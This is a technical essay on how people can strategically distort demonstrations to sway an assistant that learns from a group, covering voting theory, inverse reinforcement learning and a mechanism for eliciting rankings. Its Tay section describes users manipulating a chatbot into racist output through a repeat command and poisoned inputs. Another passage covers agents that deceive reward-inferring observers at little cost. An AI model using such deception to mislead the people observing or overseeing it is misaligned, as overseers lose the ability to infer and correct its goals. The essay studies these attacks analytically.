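The figures also depend on each person pulling only once. Under the kitchen speaker's rule, which Fickinger and colleagues also analyse, someone with ten pulls needs to distort only six of them to change their vote, so the loss is 60% of what β implies. If there are also ten deployment rounds, β is still 1, but the manipulable share is 15.2% instead of 11.1%. As the number of pulls grows, the loss falls towards half of what β implies, and the manipulable share at β = 1 rises towards 1/6.

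A different tie-break rule changes which people gain by distorting their choices, but not how many. If ties go to a fixed default, such as the kitchen speaker's factory setting, only people who like the default least can gain. They make up a third of the triangle, and a share 1/(1 + 2β) of them gain, so the overall share is again 1/(3(1 + 2β)).

### How often a group offers the chance

A third of people could gain by distorting their choices if doing so had no downside, but only when the others choose the right combination of arms. In a group of honest people, this chance arises only if all three favourites differ, which happens in 2/9 of groups if tastes are random. At least one person must also be tempted to break the tie.

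*Equilibria of Plurality Voting* (Elkind, Markakis and colleagues, 2014) proved a general condition for such a tie to be stable: when everyone has a different favourite, honest voting is an equilibrium if each person values the average of the tied options at least as much as the best of the other people's favourites. The paper assumes that people get a tiny bonus for voting honestly, which works much like a β just above zero. For three people and three arms, the condition is that nobody's second-best arm is worth more than 1/3. Each person meets it with probability 2/3, so all three do in 8/27 of ties, or about 30%. In the other 70% of ties, which make up about 16% of all groups, somebody gains by distorting their choice. At β = 1, that share of all groups drops to 6.6%.

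Rankings alone don't determine whether choosing the second-best arm pays, because they don't show whether a person would prefer a certain second choice to a lottery over all three. Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues checked every combination of rankings for three voters and three options in *An individual manipulability of positional voting rules* (2011). If everyone prefers the certain second choice, somebody can manipulate plurality voting in 22.2% of combinations, which are all the three-way ties. If everyone prefers the lottery, the share is zero. The 16% lies between these because some people in that calculation prefer the certain second choice and others prefer the lottery. If ties instead go to the first option alphabetically, the share is 16.7%.

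Groups of three are unusually favourable to honesty. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences* (2025) assumes that voters can foresee the outcome, and counts a manipulation only when the voter's ranking of the options is enough to show that the voter gains. By that standard, plurality voting is manipulable except in groups of two or three. For four voters and three options, Aleskerov and colleagues found it manipulable in 33.3% of cases, regardless of how people value ties.

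The jump occurs because a fourth person creates a new opportunity to gain by forcing a tie. Suppose two people pull arm 1, one pulls arm 2 and one pulls arm 3. Arm 1 wins outright. If the person who pulled arm 2 prefers arm 3 to arm 1, they can pull arm 3 instead and force a tie between arms 1 and 3. Everyone in that position gains in the deployment phase, including people whose second-best arm is worth less than 1/3. The formula for three people therefore does not apply to larger groups, and it probably makes plurality look safer than it is.

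### What people do with the chance

Tyszler and Schram (2011), in *Information and Strategic Voting*, tested whether people vote for their second choice more often when it is worth more. They put 288 students into groups of 12, and each group voted 40 times on three options, with ties broken at random. Students earned 10 points if their favourite won, 1 if their least favourite won, and either 3 or 8, depending on the group, if their second choice won. When equal numbers of people support each option, Ann's break-even rule applies, so switching to the second choice helps if it is worth more than the average of the three. Here that means more than 5.5 points, so switching helps when the second choice is worth 8 points but not when it is worth 3.

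| Share of votes for the second choice | Worth 3 points | Worth 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Students know only their own ranking | 5% | 19% |
| Students know how many people hold each ranking | 17% | 25% |

Students responded to the value of the second choice in the expected direction, whether or not they had information about the others. That information had a clear effect only when the second choice was worth 3 points. The difference between 19% and 25% could be due to chance. Only 1% to 2.5% of votes went to the least favourite option, so most of the switching was deliberate.

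The 19% is hard to explain if the students calculated perfectly. Without information about the others, honest voting is an equilibrium in this game whatever the second choice is worth, much as Ann does best to be honest when she knows nothing about Ben and Cy. Tyszler and Schram explain the extra switching with a model in which people make mistakes, but make fewer when a mistake would lose them more. The model predicted 31%, so the students voted honestly more often than it predicted.

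Tal, Meir and Gal (2015), in *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting*, ran more than 2,500 games with over 300 people and found large differences between individuals. Some always voted for their favourite, a few seemed to vote at random, and the largest group switched to another candidate when that looked worthwhile. In one game, participants saw a poll of an electorate of at least 103 voters before voting. When their favourite was last in the poll, 65% to 70% voted for their second choice. One vote hardly ever affected the result, so this suggests a habit of not "wasting" votes more than a calculation like Ann's.

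Both experiments correspond to β = 0, since a vote for the second choice mattered to the voter only if it changed the winner. They show that many people, but not all, will misstate a preference when doing so involves no direct loss. Neither tests whether a loss like Ann's 0.1 would have led more of them to vote honestly.

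## How much a choice must matter to the chooser before honesty is best

The kitchen speaker and the three-person vote count people's choices crudely, but no reasonable rule, however clever, can remove every reason to distort those choices if people lose nothing by doing so. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson suspected this in 1961, and Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved it for all rules that don't involve chance. Fickinger and colleagues try to get around the theorem by making people lose something when they distort their choices.

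### Gibbard's theorems

Gibbard's 1973 theorem is about game forms, which are procedures in which each person takes an action and the actions together determine an outcome. The action could be filling in a ballot or picking stations for a month. A game form is straightforward if every person, whatever their preferences, has a strategy that is best no matter what the others do. A dictator is someone who can bring about any of the possible outcomes by their action alone. The theorem is that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes and no element of chance has a dictator.

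For ranked ballots, this means that a voting rule that doesn't use chance must be open to manipulation, have a dictator or allow no more than two possible winners. Mark Satterthwaite proved this version independently in 1975, so it is usually called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A vote between two options can avoid manipulation without having a dictator, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win.

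Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, gives a proof that starts with two people, and Dana and Emil's thermostat can illustrate it. Suppose they submit rankings to a strategyproof rule that picks any setting they both put first. Dana ranks the settings cool, mild, warm, and Emil ranks them the other way round. The proof needs two facts:

- A winning setting still wins after someone changes their ranking, as long as nothing moves from below it to above it. Otherwise, a person who held one of the two rankings would do better by submitting the other.
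- A setting can't win if both people rank the same other setting above it. Moving that other setting to the top of both rankings would leave the winner unchanged, even though both people now agree on a different first choice.

Suppose that mild wins. If Dana swaps her last two settings and submits cool, warm, mild, then mild can no longer win, because both people rank warm above it. Cool can't win either, or Dana would gain by submitting this ranking. So warm wins, and it still wins if Emil then submits warm, cool, mild. But if Emil makes his swap first, the same reasoning shows that cool wins, and that it still wins after Dana's swap. The same pair of rankings would then have two different winners, which is impossible. A strategyproof rule without chance therefore never picks mild for Dana and Emil, although mild is best for them as a pair.

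Similar arguments show that if Dana gets her favourite over Emil's once, she always does. Only this step needs a third option. Demuynck then extends the result to larger groups one person at a time, by treating two members as a single voter. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, explains how Gibbard extended the result from ballots to actions of every kind. In a straightforward game form, each ranking has a strategy that is best for anyone who holds it. Letting people submit rankings and playing those strategies for them gives a strategyproof voting rule, and its dictator is also the dictator of the game form.

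Slightly more rules can be straightforward when they use chance. Gibbard (1977), *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, covers ranked ballots, and Gibbard (1978), *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, covers any finite set of actions. Apart from strategies that nobody needs, every straightforward rule is a lottery over unilateral rules, in which only one person's action has any effect, and duple rules, in which only two fixed outcomes are possible.

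The 1977 paper gives examples of rules that it calls unattractive. One draws a ballot from a hat and follows its first choice. Another draws two options from a hat and holds a majority vote between them. In the flat, each station plays a third of the time under both rules. This happens with the ballot draw because the three flatmates have different favourites, and with the majority vote because jazz beats news, news beats pop and pop beats jazz. The flatmates get an average total of 1.0 per evening, whereas always playing pop would give them 1.4.

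Dana and Emil's vote with random tie-breaks is also equivalent to drawing one of their ballots at random and following it. Gibbard showed that if a strategyproof rule for three or more options never picks something that everyone ranks below another option, it must choose one person at random, with fixed probabilities, and follow that person's ranking. If the rule must also never leave everyone worse off than some other lottery would, the same person must always decide. The coin toss between cool and warm fails this stricter test because Dana and Emil would both be better off with mild.

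### When the learning phase is almost free

If the stake weight β is zero, people care only about the assistant's action, so the theorems apply directly, with people's pulls as the actions and the assistant's rule as the game form. Fickinger and colleagues extend the result to learning phases that matter only slightly.

The result also holds when β is positive but small enough. Take any rule that Gibbard's theorems exclude. At β = 0, somebody has no single best strategy, so each of their strategies does worse than another in some situation. They have finitely many strategies, so the smallest of these shortfalls is positive, say 0.05. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the learning phase can offset at most β of any shortfall. If β is below 0.05, the person still has no single best strategy. There are finitely many rules that don't use chance, so one small enough β works for all of them. There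 are infinitely many rules that use chance, and how small β has to be depends on the rule.

A rule that was safe when choices didn't matter to the chooser can fail when they matter even slightly. Suppose the flatmates pick once each, and the speaker then plays either jazz or news, whichever more of them picked, or news if the numbers are equal. Cleo loves pop but slightly prefers jazz to news. At β = 0, she should always pick jazz. At any β between 0 and 1/8, she no longer has one best strategy, because her best pick depends on what the others pick. If they split between jazz and news, she should pick jazz, since her vote decides the result. If both pick news, her vote can't change the result, so she should pick pop, which she enjoys most.

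### Choices with consequences

Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism "collegial" if people get a large enough share of their reward through their own actions. Their December paper gives two conditions under which every collegial mechanism is straightforward. It gives no proofs, but the argument is short when each person pulls once.

Let M be the largest possible reward from an arm and 0 the smallest. A distorted pull costs the chooser at least the gap Δ, which counts β times. In return, the assistant's action can improve by at most M. So, whatever the others do,

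honest payoff − distorted payoff ≥ βΔ − M.

If rewards are whole numbers, the gap is at least 1, and honesty is best when β > M (Proposition 2). For other rewards, honesty is best when β > M/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in the group (Proposition 3). With M = 1, Cleo's gap of 0.8 requires a β above 1.25, and Ada's gap of 0.1 requires a β above 10.

These conditions are stricter than some cases require. Ann has the same rewards as Ada, and in the three-person vote she had no reason to distort her choice once β reached 2/3. The general bound is fifteen times higher because it covers every possible rule. The proof doesn't depend on the assistant's rule, so the bound holds even for a speaker that always plays the least popular station. Under the conditions in Propositions 2 and 3, people have a reason to choose honestly, but an assistant can still make poor use of what it learns.

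### How many distorted choices are worth making

The July paper considers people who pull many times before the assistant acts once. Suppose each person makes m pulls (T in the paper), and let R* be the person's highest reward. Consider someone whose share of honest pulls is below some level h. They distort more than (1 − h)m pulls and lose at least Δ on each. The assistant's single action can't be worth more than R* to them. So they would do better to be honest every time if

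m > R* / ((1 − h)Δ).

This is Theorem 7. Ada has R* = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, so she is never better off being honest less than half the time if she has more than 10 pulls, or less than 90% of the time if she has more than 50. By the same reasoning, distorting more than R*/Δ = 5 pulls can't be worthwhile for one assistant action, however many pulls she has. If the assistant acts K times, the limit is K times as high, or 150 for a month of 30 evenings.

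A few distorted choices can still decide the result. Suppose the speaker counts every pick of each station instead of giving each flatmate one vote. If everyone is honest, the three totals are equal and the speaker falls back on pop. If Ada picks news once, news takes the lead. She loses 0.1 and gains 0.3, even if the speaker will choose for only one evening. The same is true if each flatmate has a thousand turns, which makes β 1,000, far above the 10 that Proposition 3 seems to require. Ada gains by distorting one pick even though 99.9% of her picks are honest. Proposition 3's bound therefore can't hold for a series of pulls if Δ is still the gap for a single pull.

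Corollary 1 avoids this problem by using the speaker's original rule of one vote per person, which a person can change only by distorting at least half of their pulls. Let C be an upper limit on anyone's best reward and ε a lower limit on anyone's gap. Changing a vote then costs at least mε/2 and gains at most C, so it can't pay if

m > 2C/ε.

Distorting too few pulls to change the vote lowers a person's own reward without affecting what the assistant does. With C = 1 and ε = 0.1, just over 20 pulls from each person are enough to make honesty best when the assistant takes one action. For K actions, the bound is 2KC/ε, or 20K with the same values.

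The bound can be roughly halved if each person's rewards add up to 1 and ties go to one of the tied arms. Moving a vote away from a favourite then can't make the favourite win, so the best result a person can get by switching is their second-best arm. With a gap of at least 0.1, that arm's reward is at most 0.45, and the condition becomes m > 9K. The bound can't fall much further, because someone with rewards of 0.55, 0.45 and 0 gains almost 0.45 a round by switching if their honest vote would produce a tie that goes to their worst arm.

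### Ties, long demonstrations and people who react

Someone who values jazz and news at 0.5 each, and pop at 0, can honestly choose either jazz or news. Suppose each flatmate has one vote and pop wins a three-way tie. This person should vote for jazz if the other two vote for jazz and pop, but for news if the other two vote for news and pop. So no strategy is best whatever the others do, even if β is a million.

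Propositions 2 and 3 and Corollary 1 all cover people with tied favourites, because they measure the gap from the highest reward to the next lower one, regardless of ties for first place. These people still have to guess which favourite to pull, so the claim that everyone has a dominant strategy is too strong. It is still true that nobody gains by pulling an arm that isn't one of their favourites. Requiring everyone to have a unique favourite would repair the results. Exact ties are unlikely when rewards vary continuously, but Proposition 2 assumes whole-number rewards. If three arms each have a random whole-number reward from 0 to 10, about 13% of people have a tie for first place.

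Another problem with the December propositions is that they are stated for trajectories (sequences of steps, such as a route across a grid), but M limits the reward for only one step. The assistant's whole route might be worth many times M. Over 40 steps with whole-number rewards of at most M, the safe bound is 40M instead of M.

The gap must also be measured between total rewards rather than single-step rewards. Suppose one two-step route earns 1 and then 0, while another earns 0.5 and then 0.49. The highest single-step reward is at least 0.5 above any other, but the totals differ by only 0.01. An incentive a fiftieth as large as the single-step gap suggests could therefore make a demonstrator switch routes. A correct bound divides the largest possible difference between two routes' total rewards by the difference between the best total and the next best.

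Honesty can also fail to be best when people react to one another's choices. The July model lets each person's choices depend on everything the group has done so far. Suppose Ben will vote for jazz if Ada picks news on her first turn, and for news otherwise. Cleo votes for pop. If Ada is always honest, the votes split and she gets pop. If she picks news on her first turn and jazz on the other nine, she and Ben both vote for jazz. She loses 0.1 once and gains 0.4 every evening after that. Corollary 1 fails here because she has changed Ben's vote without changing her own.

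Hiding everyone's picks until the end of the learning phase would help, but more pulls wouldn't. Theorem 7 is more robust if people's payoffs include only their own pulls, as in the December version. Other people's reactions can then affect Ada only through the assistant's action, whose value the theorem already accounts for. In the July version, Ada also hears what the others play, so if her first pick influences what they play for the rest of the month, her gain can grow with the number of turns.

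### An honest group with little left for the assistant to do

The main objection to collegial mechanisms is that they secure honesty by making the assistant unimportant. The table applies Corollary 1 to the flat, with C = 1 and a gap of 0.1.

| Evenings the speaker will choose for | Picks needed from each flatmate | Evenings of training in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 20 | over 60 |
| 30 | over 600 | over 1,800 (almost 5 years) |
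| 365 | over 7,300 | over 21,900 (60 years) |

Even the tighter bound of 9K would require more than two years of training for a month of service. Proposition 3 has the same drawback. An honest person gets their best reward from their own pulls, so the assistant can contribute at most 1/(1 + β) of their total payoff. With a gap of 0.1, β must exceed 10, so the assistant's share is less than a tenth.

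Fickinger and colleagues reply, fairly, that demonstrations collected "in the field" can have consequences regardless of what the assistant does later. β equals m/K only when every round counts equally, but people often have much more at stake in their own work than in what an assistant learns from it. For example, when a thermostat learns from a household's settings over several winters, the people choosing those settings mostly just want to be warm.

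But the reply works only if the consequences reflect what people want from the assistant. The model uses the same rewards in both phases, and the Tay example doesn't fit this. Someone who writes a racist message from a work account risks trouble with their employer whether or not they would enjoy a racist chatbot. Learning from work accounts might well have kept Tay polite, but that would have reflected employees' caution rather than their tastes.

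The objection is also weaker if honesty only has to be best on average. The bounds cover the case where a person is certain their vote will decide the result. If they think there is only a 1% chance of that, their expected gain is a hundred times smaller, and the requirement falls from 20K pulls to 0.2K. For a month of service, just over six picks each would be enough. This average requirement seems more relevant to large groups than the guarantee does, but it relies on people judging their influence realistically. In the online voting games, many people abandoned a trailing favourite even when their vote had almost no chance of mattering.

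The objection therefore succeeds against the guarantees, which apply only when the assistant matters very little. It is weaker against the broader idea that people distort their choices less when those choices have consequences for them, since a modest loss can outweigh a small chance of changing the result.

### Lying costs in economics

Economists had already studied settings where lying has a downside for the liar. Fickinger and colleagues describe their model as a soft version of partial verification, in which a system can detect lies that stray too far from the truth. They cite *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Reporting Costs* by Andrew Kephart and Vincent Conitzer (2016). The revelation principle normally lets a designer consider only rules under which people tell the truth, because these rules can achieve any result that other rules can. The principle can fail when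 misreporting has a downside for the person doing it.

The two thermostat offices show how. Honest choices look the same in both, but mild is the best setting in the first and worth nothing to anyone in the second. Suppose the assistant plays mild if both people have picked it at least once, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between cool and warm. In the first office, if Emil picks mild once, Dana should too if the assistant will act for more than two rounds, because she loses 0.2 once and gains 0.1 in each round the assistant acts. In the second office, picking mild would only hurt.

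The assistant can now choose the best setting in both offices because distorting a choice hurts the chooser little in one and a lot in the other. If people had to choose honestly, the assistant would lose this information. But under this rule, a person's best choice can depend on what the other person does. If Emil never picks mild, Dana has no reason to pick it either, and the two can get stuck with the coin toss.

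*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies a sender who knows a number and wants a receiver to believe it is higher than it is. Lying costs might come from audits, the effort of falsifying accounts or a dislike of lying. They rise faster and faster as the lie gets bigger, so they are close to zero for a very small lie. Kartik finds that nearly every sender exaggerates, however large the lying costs are, and that senders with the highest true numbers all make the same claims. The receiver expects exaggeration and discounts the claims, which keeps senders exaggerating because the receiver would underestimate the number of anyone who told the truth. As lying costs become very large, exaggeration shrinks towards zero.

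The bandit has a finite threshold for honesty because its arms are separate, and even the smallest distortion costs Δ. A thermostat dial has no such gap. Suppose Dana wants 22 degrees, Emil sets the dial to 20, and the assistant will use the average of their settings. If Dana's discomfort is the square of the difference from 22, her best setting is

22 + 2/(4β + 1).

At β = 0, she sets the dial to 24 and gets exactly the temperature she wants. She exaggerates by 0.4 degrees at β = 1, by about 0.05 at β = 10 and by about 0.005 at β = 100. She never sets the dial to exactly 22, however large β becomes.

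## Exaggerated demonstrations against inverse reinforcement learning

A thermostat dial lets people exaggerate their preferences in a way that voting does not. Dana wants 22 degrees but sets the dial higher to offset Emil's setting, which moves her choice away from a compromise, whereas Ann distorted hers in the three-person vote by moving towards one. Fickinger and colleagues showed in both of their 2020 papers that people can also exaggerate to sway an assistant that learns from whole demonstrations, such as a route from start to finish, and averages them.

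### How an assistant matches features

Inverse reinforcement learning usually describes a demonstration by its features, which are quantities people might care about. Suppose Dana and Emil each steer a delivery robot around a park for 40 minutes, and the features are the minutes the robot spends on grass, gravel and paving. A reward function gives each surface a weight, and a route's total reward is the sum of each surface's minutes times its weight. The assistant has to work out the weights from the routes.

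Brian Ziebart and colleagues published a widely used method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in 2008. It assumes that people make the same graded slips as in the bandit, so the probability of a route is proportional to e to the power of its total reward. It then looks for the weights that make the observed routes most likely. To do this, it compares two numbers for each feature:

average amount in the demonstrations − average amount the current weights predict.

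If the demonstrations average 20 minutes on gravel and the current weights predict 12, the method raises the weight of gravel. It stops when the demonstrated and predicted averages match for every feature, which is called feature matching. The robot then takes the best route under the fitted weights. The method is still in use. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to payment fraud, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses it to teach robots from demonstrations.

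The simplest way to learn from several demonstrators is to pool their routes and fit one set of weights. The assistant then uses only the average and ignores who demonstrated what. This is reasonable if everyone wants roughly the same thing. Fickinger and colleagues cite a result by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues that feature matching finds a good policy when the demonstrators' rewards are random variations on a common one. But if Dana loves gravel and Emil hates it, the average describes neither of them.

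Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* that apprenticeship learning and a newer method based on neural networks also use the demonstrator's average features. Changing that average can therefore change what the observer infers.

The bandit is the special case in which each arm is its own feature. Matching the averages then means predicting each arm as often as people pulled it, so the best arm under the fitted weights is the one with the most pulls. The speaker that counts every pick works this way, and Ada could sway it with a single evening of news. Pooled feature matching therefore isn't straightforward, which is Theorem 4 of the July paper.

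### Pulling the average towards yourself

Suppose the thermostat again uses the average of the two settings, but Emil now demonstrates 18 degrees. If Dana honestly demonstrates 22, the room will be at 20. If she demonstrates 26, it will be at 22, which is what she wants. Emil is then 4 degrees from his favourite temperature instead of 2. If each person's discomfort is the square of their distance from their favourite temperature, the pair's total discomfort doubles from 8 to 16.

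With N people and any number of features, the same reasoning gives the target in the 2020 papers:

features to demonstrate = N × (features you want) − (sum of everyone else's features).

For Dana, this is 2 × 22 − 18 = 26. Someone who hits the target exactly makes the pooled average match their own undistorted behaviour, so the assistant acts as if it served only them.

In a larger group, a person often can't exaggerate enough to bring the average to their target. If nine other people demonstrate 18 degrees, Dana would have to demonstrate 58 to bring the average to 22. If the dial stops at 30, she can only raise the average from 18.4 to 19.2.

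She also has to know what the others will demonstrate. If she sets 26 because she expects 18 from Emil, but he sets 22, the room ends up at 24 and she would have done better to be honest.

Emil can exaggerate too. If he wants 18 and both care only about the deployment phase, each keeps exaggerating more to offset the other until one of them reaches the end of the dial. The table shows where they end up.

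| Range of the dial | Dana sets | Emil sets | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 to 30 | 30 | 6 | 18 |
| 10 to 35 | 34 | 10 | 22 |

The room settles at the midpoint of the dial if that is between 18 and 22, and otherwise at whichever favourite is closer to the midpoint. The range the manufacturer chose therefore affects the result more than either person's preferred temperature. An assistant that took the median of a larger group's settings would remove the incentive to exaggerate, at least for a single number like a temperature.

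If Dana and Emil also experience their own settings during the learning phase, they stop escalating sooner. With a stake weight of β and a wide enough dial, each exaggerates by 1/β degrees. At β = 1, Dana sets 23 and Emil 17, and at β = 0.1 they set 32 and 8. The room ends up at 20 in both cases, as it would if both were honest, so they gain nothing from the uncomfortable settings. They also exaggerate more because they react to each other. If Emil stayed at 18, Dana would exaggerate by only 0.8 degrees at β = 1 and by 2.9 at β = 0.1.

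### Finding the best exaggeration quickly

Dana can work out her best setting in her head, but a route through a building has many steps and features. Fickinger and colleagues argue that manipulation is still feasible to compute when the assistant uses feature matching. Voting theorists have sometimes hoped that this kind of complexity would make manipulation too hard to compute, even when Gibbard's theorems show that it is possible.

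A direct search would be hopeless, because four possible moves at each of 40 steps give about 10^24 sequences. The December paper instead solves for the probability that the demonstrator should be in each cell and make each move at each step. On a grid of 30 cells, that means 30 × 4 × 40 = 4,800 unknown probabilities. They must satisfy linear equations, because the probability of being in a cell at one step must equal the total probability of having moved there from the step before. The expected features are also linear in these probabilities.

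The task is then to minimize the sum of squared differences between the expected features and the target. This is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. The solver was very fast in the December experiments.

Proposition 1 of that paper states that a person's best-response trajectory can be found in polynomial time, but the solution its proof gives may be a random mixture of trajectories rather than a single one. Finding a single trajectory whose features add up to a target can be as hard as the NP-hard subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. The search is still easy if there are only a few features and they are small whole-number counts.

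Getting close to the target also may not give the best result, because the squared distance weights every feature equally, including features the person doesn't care about. The July paper more carefully describes its solver as heuristic and its answers as approximate best responses. Neither problem does much to restore the hope, though, because a manipulator only needs a demonstration that works better than an honest one, and the solver can supply good candidates.

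### The gridworld tests

Fickinger and colleagues tried this in July 2020 on a gridworld, a simulated map on which an agent moves from cell to cell. The grid had 5 by 6 cells, three features and a horizon of 40 steps. Two simulated people each gave one demonstration. The assistant pooled the demonstrations, fitted a reward to them by the maximum entropy method and followed the best route under that reward.

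The second person's weights on the three features were (0.9, 1, 0), and the first person was always honest. The second person did best to be honest too when the first person's weights were (1, 0, 0), but when those weights were (0, 0, 1), the route the solver found for the second person differed from the honest one.

The likely reason is how much the two people's interests overlap. A robot that pursues only the first feature still earns the second person 0.9 per unit, so that person would gain little by pulling the robot away. A robot that pursues only the third feature earns that person nothing. The best demonstration therefore depends on the partner, just as Ann's best pull depended on Ben and Cy.

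In December, the researchers varied β, how much the second person cared about their own demonstration, and plotted the welfare produced by the robot's route. When β rose above about 100, the second person had an incentive to be honest and social welfare increased significantly. So exaggeration hurt the pair in this grid, whereas Ann's distorted pull would more often help her group than harm it.

The figure of 100 is hard to carry over to other settings, because β doesn't quite mean the stake weight here. The solver weighs β times the demonstrator's own reward against the squared distance from the target features, whereas the model uses the reward from the robot's route instead of that distance. Counting every feature in half-units would double all the totals. This would double the reward term, quadruple the squared distance, and move the threshold from 100 to 200, although nothing about the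 people or the grid had changed.

The tests also had only one strategic person, who knew exactly what the other would demonstrate. The results show that a computer can find misleading demonstrations for this kind of learner, but not how often people would find them without a solver, or how large a β would keep two strategic people honest at once.

### Exaggeration that helps and exaggeration that misleads

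An assistant can't discount every demonstration that looks exaggerated, because good teachers exaggerate too. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues found in two experiments that people perform a task differently when trying to teach it, and that standard inverse reinforcement learning benefits from the difference. *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations* (2024) applies the same idea to two robot arms that have to lift a pot together. One arm exaggerates its movement toward its intended handle, so the other infers the plan sooner. A person who takes a conspicuous detour to a patch of gravel may be teaching the assistant that they like gravel or trying to outweigh someone else's dislike of it.

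Since 2024, researchers have studied deliberately misleading behaviour mainly as a way to protect secrets. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, give the example of rangers whose patrols could reveal to poachers where the animals are. Making the patrols more random doesn't solve the problem, because an observer who knows the overall pattern can still recover how the rangers rank different ways of patrolling, for much the same reason that graded slips revealed Dana's full preferences. The paper's algorithm steers the patrols towards inferior routes while guaranteeing a minimum reward. It hid the rewards better than earlier methods and remained effective against two learning algorithms adapted to account for deception.

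Kim and colleagues measured how much such deception reduces a system's reward. They simulated a network with five machines, in which an observer used inverse reinforcement learning to find the real ones among decoys. With one real machine and no deception, the neural-network version of the method found it in all 100 runs. At a moderate level of deception, it never found the machine, but at a higher level it did in 42 runs. Across the types of deception they tested, the system kept at least 98% of its best possible reward.

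If people could mislead an assistant while giving up so little reward, consequences would protect it less than one might hope. For example, if a person gave up 2% of the reward from their demonstrations to make the assistant's actions 10% better for themselves, honesty would be the better choice only at a β above 5. However, the 98% figure probably makes deception look easier than it is. Decoys earned only 1% as much as real machines, so having them behave oddly sacrificed almost no reward, and a person steering a robot through the park has no decoys to use.

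Other recent work studies people or programs that act strategically towards one another. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) infers players' rewards from how they play, and *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) examines how far others can exploit policies copied from several experts. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) is closer to the problem of serving a group. It adapts voting methods to combine people's policies instead of averaging their demonstrations. But Gibbard's theorems still apply to a voting method if people can choose which policy to show.

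*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) proves that an observer can learn what players want by attaching payments to their actions. This is similar to giving demonstrations consequences, except that the observer sets the consequences. The players adapt to the payments using learning rules that keep their regret low, which is less strategic than planning around what the observer will conclude.

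### Tay

The December paper's real-world example is the Twitter chatbot Tay, which Microsoft released on 23 March 2016 and took offline within a day. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) quotes Microsoft's explanation that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. Peter Lee, head of Microsoft's research division, apologised and blamed a "critical oversight", but did not say what the company had overlooked. The American magazine Reason (2016) doubted that the pranksters had needed to coordinate.

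Many of Tay's worst tweets involved no learning. Tay had a "repeat after me" function that let users dictate what it posted. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who failed to provoke an antisemitic remark and then got one with this command. Other users, including some from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, noticed and joined in. A review of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets, in a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, also found that many of the nastiest were the result of copying.

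Some offensive replies did not come from the command. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered with a remark about Hitler. Reason and BuzzFeed News reported that Tay reused racist material from users in its own replies. Its original training may also have influenced its replies. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Microsoft had built Tay on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. The public accounts don't show how much each contributed.

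Fickinger and colleagues list three problems with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Its users knew they could manipulate it, they wanted entertainment while Microsoft wanted a bot that talked like a normal person, and the pranksters wanted something different from other users. The pranksters got their way by sending extremely racist messages, and by sending a very large number of them. The paper compares the extreme messages to exaggerated demonstrations that pull a compromise towards the option one person prefers.

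That comparison fits only part of what happened. Dana exaggerates because she wants 22 degrees and has to set 26 to get it. A prankster who sent Tay racist messages to get racist tweets was asking for what they wanted, which counts as honest in the model. Some may have gone further than they wanted Tay to go, but the reports contain no evidence of it. The number of messages fits feature matching better, since anyone who contributes more demonstrations to a pooled average gets more weight. When Tay repeated a sentence on command, one user determined the whole output, so there was no average to distort.

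A higher β would not have stopped pranksters who enjoyed sending racist messages, because they were already following their immediate reward. Learning from work accounts instead would probably have deterred most users from both dictating slurs and teaching them. But many of the worst tweets came from one command, and Microsoft could have prevented those by removing it.

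## An assistant that gets people to reveal their full rankings

Even if everyone is honest, the assistant learns too little when people only pull their favourite arms. It never finds out that Dana and Emil both have mild as a decent second choice. Fickinger and colleagues end both of their 2020 papers with a mechanism meant to solve this. It lets each person get reward from each arm only once, so anyone who wants more has to move on to their second choice, and then their third. They claim that this gives people a reason to reveal their whole ranking, and that the arm the mechanism then plays can't fall too far short of the best one for the group.

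### The algorithm

The December paper by Fickinger and colleagues sets out the procedure as Algorithm 1. It has up to M rounds, one for each arm, and every round goes as follows:

1. Each person in turn takes control and picks an arm.
2. If the person hasn't picked that arm before, the assistant carries out the pull and the person gets the reward. The arm also gets 1/t points, where t is the number of the round. If the person has picked it before, nothing happens.
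3. After everyone's turn, the assistant stops with probability 1 − 2^(−1/M) and plays a random arm.

If the assistant completes all M rounds, it plays an arm with probability proportional to its points.

The stopping probability makes the two endings equally likely. The assistant continues after each round with probability 2^(−1/M), so it gets through all M rounds with probability (2^(−1/M))^M = 1/2. With three arms, it stops after each round with probability 20.6%. The July paper by Fickinger and colleagues instead gives 2^(−1/M) as the probability of playing a random arm. With three arms, the assistant would then stop after each round with probability 79.4% and use the points less than 1% of the time, so the December formula must be the intended one.

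Suppose Dana and Emil go through all three rounds and pull the thermostat settings in their true order.

| | Cool | Mild | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from Dana | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Points from Emil | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total points | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Chance in the points lottery | 4/11 | 3/11 | 4/11 |
| Sum of their true rewards | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

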